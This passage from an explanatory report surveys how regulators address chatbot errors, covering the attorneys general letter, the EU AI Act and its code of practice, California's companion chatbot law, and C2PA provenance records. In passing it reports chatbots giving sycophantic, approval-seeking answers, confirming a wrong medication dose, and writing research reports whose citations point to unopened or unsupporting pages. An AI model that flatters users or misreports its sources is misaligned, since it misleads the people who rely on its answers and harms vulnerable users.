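Developers also compete on price. 极客公园 puts the average cost of a benchmark task at $4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 for Anthropic's leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had just cut Astra's prices by 20%. Some of the most dependable ways to catch errors need more computation, which gives a company competing on cost a reason to leave them to its customers. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, for example, would at least double the cost of a task.

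### What regulators have asked for

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Inside Investigator quotes their complaint about a rise in "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) lists deaths that the coalition connects with chatbots, including the suicides of two teenagers. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings by 16 January 2026.

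In the letter, the attorneys general threaten civil and criminal action under existing state laws. The letter creates no new duties. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) explains that the attorneys general regard sycophantic outputs as "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users) and point to existing duties to warn of risks and not to market defective products. They also want companies to keep monitoring their products after release.

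Recall procedures could matter a great deal for error correction. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update was in effect a recall, but OpenAI itself decided when the problem was serious enough to require one. A regulator with the power to order recalls would supply part of the penalty that Rowe says is missing. It would need a way to measure sycophancy and a limit on how much is acceptable to use that power well, and the coalition's announcement includes neither. Fox Rothschild describes a sycophantic output as one where a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", which would be hard to prove from a single polite reply that confirms a wrong dose.

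The states may also have trouble acting together for long. In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

Few of the binding duties in the European Union's AI Act concern whether an answer is right. Companies that make general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for "systemic" risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply and lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation is the closest to sycophancy, but the code covers manipulation on a large scale or of people making high-stakes decisions,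 so it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that agrees with a nursing student.

The Act does require systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that grades students or screens job applicants, to be accurate enough for their purpose. Their instructions for use must state how accurate they are. That figure covers the system as a whole, so users can't tell from it which answers are likely to be wrong. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because students use it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

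California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Operators must tell people they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

| Rule or demand | Citations | Confidence statements | Resistance to sycophancy | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attorneys general's letter | No | General warnings only | Yes, but with no stated measure | State attorneys general, through existing law |
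| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | No | No | The European Commission, which can demand documents, test models and impose fines |
| EU code of practice | No | No | Only where it amounts to serious manipulation | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | An accuracy figure for the whole system | No | Mostly the maker, then national authorities |
| California's companion chatbot law | No | No | No | The state, through annual reports, and injured users, through lawsuits |

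Developers have considerable freedom over all three mechanisms. The EU can fine a maker of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a penalty that large companies have reason to take seriously. But a company could comply fully with the EU's rules and still sell a chatbot that cites pages it hasn't opened.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. If a mechanism relied on such a code, its availability to a school would depend on which company's chatbot the school bought.

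### A standard that companies do share

The EU Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. One way to mark a file is the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so competitors can agree on a common record. It works roughly like this:

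1. A camera, editing program or AI image generator writes a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and what edits followed. The list can also name the person or organisation responsible.
2. The tool calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a cryptographic key, and a certificate shows who holds that key.
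4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, nobody has altered the file or the record since the signing.

Suppose someone photographs the textbook page that gives the paracetamol limit as 6 g. The record could correctly show which camera took the picture, on what day, and that nobody has edited it, but the dose would still be wrong. A valid signature could make the misprint more convincing to a reader who takes "verified" to mean "correct".

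A C2PA record describes a whole file, but a source trail has to link each claim to its source. Perfect C2PA data for an AI research report might show that GPT-6.2 produced it and when, but not which page the third sentence came from. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot or a copied paragraph doesn't include it.

Companies can agree on this standard more easily than on one for claims. Software can check a signature in a fraction of a second, and a valid signature never reveals that the product made a mistake. A standard for claims would need to store the sentence, the passage cited for it, and a judgement of whether the passage supports the sentence. Onweller and colleagues checked the citations in GPT-5.4's research reports and found that more than half did not support their sentences. The first developer to adopt such a standard would reveal how often its own product makes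 this kind of error.
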